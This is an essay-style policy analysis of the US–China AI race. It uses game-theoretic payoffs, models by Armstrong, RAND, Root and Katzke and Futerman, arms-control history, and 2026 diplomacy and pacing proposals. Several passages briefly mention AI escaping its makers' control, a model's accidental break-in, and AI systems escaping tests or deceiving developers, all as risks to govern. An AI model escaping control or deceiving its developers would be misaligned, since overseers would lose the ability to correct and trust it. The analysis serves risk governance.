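A state's decision to join the race depends on how much danger it would add, so even an extremely dangerous race may not restrain anyone. If the rival's program alone carried a 60% risk of catastrophe, a state would still join as long as the total risk stayed below 64%. Its leaders would reason that catastrophe was likely anyway and that they might as well try to win.

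The danger can even give states a reason to be reckless. With risks of 5% and 20%, each state wants to race if the other pauses but to pause if the other races. This is the game of chicken, and a state can win it by convincing its rival that it will never stop.

A fast takeoff probably raises the risk of catastrophe, because developers have less time to find and fix problems, but it also makes winning more valuable and losing worse. If winning is worth 50 and losing −50, racing alone at a 15% risk is worth 27.5, and the assurance game at 15% and 20% becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Faster progress therefore makes a joint pause more likely only if leaders' fear of losing control grows faster than their fear of each other.

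### Leaders who see different games

Suppose Washington believes the risks are 5% and 10%, while Beijing believes they are 15% and 20%. Washington thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. Beijing would pause if Washington did, but it sees Washington racing and races too. Each government has made a sensible choice given its beliefs, even though Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe.

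Beijing could try to persuade Washington that the danger is greater, but American officials would have reason to be suspicious, because a country that is behind benefits if the country ahead slows down. Chinese officials have the same suspicion about American warnings.

Agreeing about the risk may not be enough either. Suppose both governments privately put the risks at 15% and 20%, but neither knows what the other thinks. If q is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is better when

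(1 − q) × (−23.5) > q × (−6.5) + (1 − q) × (−20)

which is true if q is above 35%. With risks of 10% and 15%, q would have to be above 80%. Governments can therefore manage with much less trust when the danger is clearly large than when it only just justifies a pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Experts' estimates fall on both sides of the 9% threshold in the example. That threshold depends on invented payoffs, and the survey questions were not about a race, but well-informed advisers to the same president could easily disagree about which game the country is in.

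Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising and that a moratorium is becoming easier to sustain. Their evidence includes open letters from leading researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the poll is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and neither government has to follow it. Critics of a moratorium point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive presented a plan in September 2025 to pursue superintelligence, backed by about $53 billion of investment.

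### What the formal models add

The worked example allows a state only to race or to pause. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose how careful to be. Each team's score is its ability minus the precautions it takes, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

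1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if this is negative. Here n is the number of teams and µ is how much ability matters compared with taking risks. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If e and µ are both 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether.

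The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. For two fully hostile teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions than one that doesn't know where its rival stands. This counts against Sarah Kreps's argument that a fast race would be safer if rivals could watch each other's progress. It does not count against inspections during a pause, which would show each side whether the other had stopped, not how close it was to winning.

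Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, which makes recklessness more likely from the start. When Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption, they find conditions in which both states pause out of self-interest. They also find a case in which a state that is far ahead pauses for safety while its rival keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. A cautious leader therefore can't count on its rival to follow. In their model, some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. A fast takeoff would remove that uncertainty, and so weaken the case for pausing when a pause mattered most.

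RAND's version is Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose between steady and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, x is a steady country's chance of beating one that accelerates, and c is the cost that acceleration imposes on both. Suppose that A is 30, B is 10 and x is 20%. Accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 6. If c is less than 6, both accelerate. If it is more than 6, they can settle on steady development, but only if each expects the other to do the same.

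In this model the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country always wants to accelerate if its rival will. The worked example drops that assumption, so it also includes cases where a country holds back while its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues recognize that a second country accelerating might add to the danger. How much it would add may be the most important number in the argument, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

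Abraham and colleagues also examine a race that lasts many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier if steady development leaves countries better off in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Suppose c is 4, so accelerating brings a net gain of 2 if AGI arrives and a net loss of 0.5 in each round that it doesn't. Both countries can stick to steady development if the chance of AGI in any round is below 20%. Above that, they accelerate. This supports the idea that slow progress gives rivals more reason to cooperate, but the result depends on accelerating being worse in the short run. AI companies that release better models sooner seem to be earning more, which would make cooperation harder.

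Root (2026) is gloomier in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both countries choose to sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons," repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can help in RAND's other model but hurts here, possibly because Root's countries can use each round to damage each other as well as to punish cheating. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others.

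None of these models can predict whether the United States and China will cooperate, because their payoffs are either assumed or left open. In all of them, a catastrophe that both sides fear can make cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most direct case that shared danger should produce restraint. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper argues that if both beliefs are true, racing is self-defeating.

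Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of the AI. A system able to overwhelm every army on Earth would be catastrophic if it acted against its makers, and progress fast enough to produce such a lead would leave them little time to develop controls. Even if they kept control, the few people who commanded the system could overpower the rest of their country and end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

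Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each prefers a joint pause to winning, so neither would cheat unless it expected the other to. Inspections could therefore be imperfect, as long as they made each side confident enough that the other wouldn't cheat, as the 35% threshold in the worked example illustrates.

They conclude too quickly that the United States and China would both prefer not to build superintelligence if it carried any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval. The 5% chance of catastrophe in the worked example is not negligible, but it still produces a prisoner's dilemma. An American president who feared Chinese domination more than the example assumes would race even at 15%.

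In one of their own illustrations, the United States is 90% sure that it can control superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Racing therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States races. If inspections could cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be safer. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether inspections would work.

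The argument's weakest premise is that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to need the largest data centers and to have few ties to the civilian economy. They admit that it would be harder to spot if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. The premise already looked doubtful by 2026. Anthropic sells Claude to the public and also uses it to lead about a quarter of its AI research, so the product and the possible route to superintelligence are the same system. A treaty that banned the pursuit of superintelligence but permitted the product would have to regulate what a company does with its own model.

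### Why earlier dangers did not unite the great powers

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states repeatedly fail to act together against threats to humanity's survival. His dissertation, summarized in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

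Building on securitization theory, Sears argues that the great powers may be able to agree on extraordinary measures when leaders describe a danger as a threat to humanity, but that leaders usually put national power first when they describe it as a threat to their own nation. Sears concludes that joint action fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat." Which fear is stronger depends on how stable the balance of power is, how influential the domestic groups promoting each view are, and what leaders believe.

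In 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side would accept being vulnerable while it waited for the other to act, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Countries did agree to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons program after signing it.

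All of Sears's conditions look unfavorable for AI during a fast takeoff. The balance of power would change rapidly, and companies that profit from a race would have strong influence in Washington. Leaders might not take loss of control seriously until they could also see that someone was about to win the race. Under gradual diffusion, the balance of power would be steadier, but the danger might seem too remote to justify extraordinary measures.

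Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and the AI case was still unfolding when Sears died in 2023. Although Washington and Moscow failed to agree in 1946, they signed important arms control treaties from the 1960s onward, once each could destroy the other and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both. It is much less certain that rivals in AI would have a similarly frightening experience that they could survive and learn from.

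### Checking that a rival has stopped

Inspections could make a pause stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. With risks of 5% and 10%, secretly racing during a pause is worth 4.5 if the cheater succeeds. If the rival finds out at once and starts racing too, the cheater gets −10. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught exceeds

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 10) ≈ 31%

This works only if the rival can catch up after discovering the deception. Inspectors who uncovered a secret program after four months might save an agreement during a slow transition but be too late during a fast one.

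The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspectors could do this job for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where agreements are hardest to verify because a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both the armed forces and the economy depend heavily on it. Inspectors have to see a great deal to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widely used, what they see will reveal military and commercial secrets. An inspector who visits a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's army, but one who examines a leading AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might learn a lot.

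Katzke and Futerman use an earlier version of Vaynman and Volpe's theory to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept that states can't verify limits on AI in general, but think superintelligence is different because nobody has built it into an economy yet. To verify a limit on it, they would combine satellite images of data centers with whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that help check how their owners use them. This seems workable for a limit on the size of a training run, but much less convincing for a limit on how much research AI systems do, which a company could exceed without building anything. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements, but each side would then have to trust the AI.

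Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious goal: keeping AI-enabled weapons easy to distinguish from civilian products. They note that long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets once had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos but still launched space rockets from above ground. This made the missiles much easier to identify, although nobody did it for arms control.

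Leading states and companies could make similar choices about AI by forming what Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel." Its members might require military AI to carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware and keep a record of its reasoning that auditors could follow. They would share military AI only with countries that accepted the rules. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments are large customers. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

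A cartel would suit gradual diffusion far better than a fast takeoff. Vaynman and Volpe say it can work only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its enemies, and nobody can keep a lead secret for long. A cartel would also do little about loss of control, because a system that escapes its makers could easily come from a commercial laboratory, and a rule for marking military AI would not apply to it.

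### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took first steps toward cooperation in 2026. Axios reported that Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents after a summit in September. The incident channel may be more useful, because it would let American officials explain an accidental break-in by an American model before Beijing chose a response.

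President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

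Without the text, each side can remember the promise differently. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that someone switches the system on in the morning. President Biden and Xi set a better precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House recorded the agreement in its published account.

Even a written promise about military decisions would not cover a company that handed its research over to AI. Friendly words also reveal little about intentions, because a state that plans to race still gains if its rival pauses. In the assurance game at 15% and 20%, that state gets −6.5 instead of −20, so it too has a strong incentive to talk about human control. The talks, like the *Qiushi* essay that month, may have made each government slightly more confident that the other takes the danger seriously,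 but neither has yet given up anything it values.

### Slowing down at home

Some of the strongest pressure for restraint in 2026 came from inside the American AI industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, two years after proposing that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call.

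In November, Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait is aimed at the feedback loop that could cause a fast takeoff, and Congress could impose it without China's agreement. But if the United States is about six months ahead, one wait would use up a third to half of its lead, and two waits of 90 days nearly all of it. American officials would probably tolerate that only if China waited too, or if they thought Chinese companies were further behind than those companies' models suggest.

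In the worked example, partial safety measures that cut the risks from 15% and 20% to 5% and 10% make a race less dangerous but more tempting, because they turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that would have raced anyway are better off, at −10 instead of −20, but two that were about to agree on a pause might abandon it. Since Washington and Beijing were nowhere near a joint pause in late 2026, making the race safer looks like the better option for now.

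Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic could afford inspections that a smaller company could not, but the rules would fall most heavily on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Beijing also has a reason to distrust the plan, because Amodei has long supported chip controls.

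American companies are in a race game too, and antitrust law may keep them from agreeing among themselves to slow down. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. A rule imposed by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, and the companies would not have to trust one another.

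### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and a proposal from a country that is not trying to win the race may raise less suspicion than one from either of them.

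Disclosure could be the most valuable part. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires governments to share an understanding of the risk and to know that they share it. If independent experts from several countries checked reports of AI systems escaping tests or deceiving their developers, Washington and Beijing would have the same evidence to argue about. But companies would resist publishing anything that helped competitors, and a government might hide an incident that exposed a secret program.

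As of early December 2026, the compact was a proposal with no published text and no commitment from either great power. If AI spreads over decades, a modest agreement in 2027 could lead to a stronger one, as early nuclear agreements did. But the first company might hand its research over to AI while diplomats were still negotiating the definition of "human control" if a takeoff began that year.
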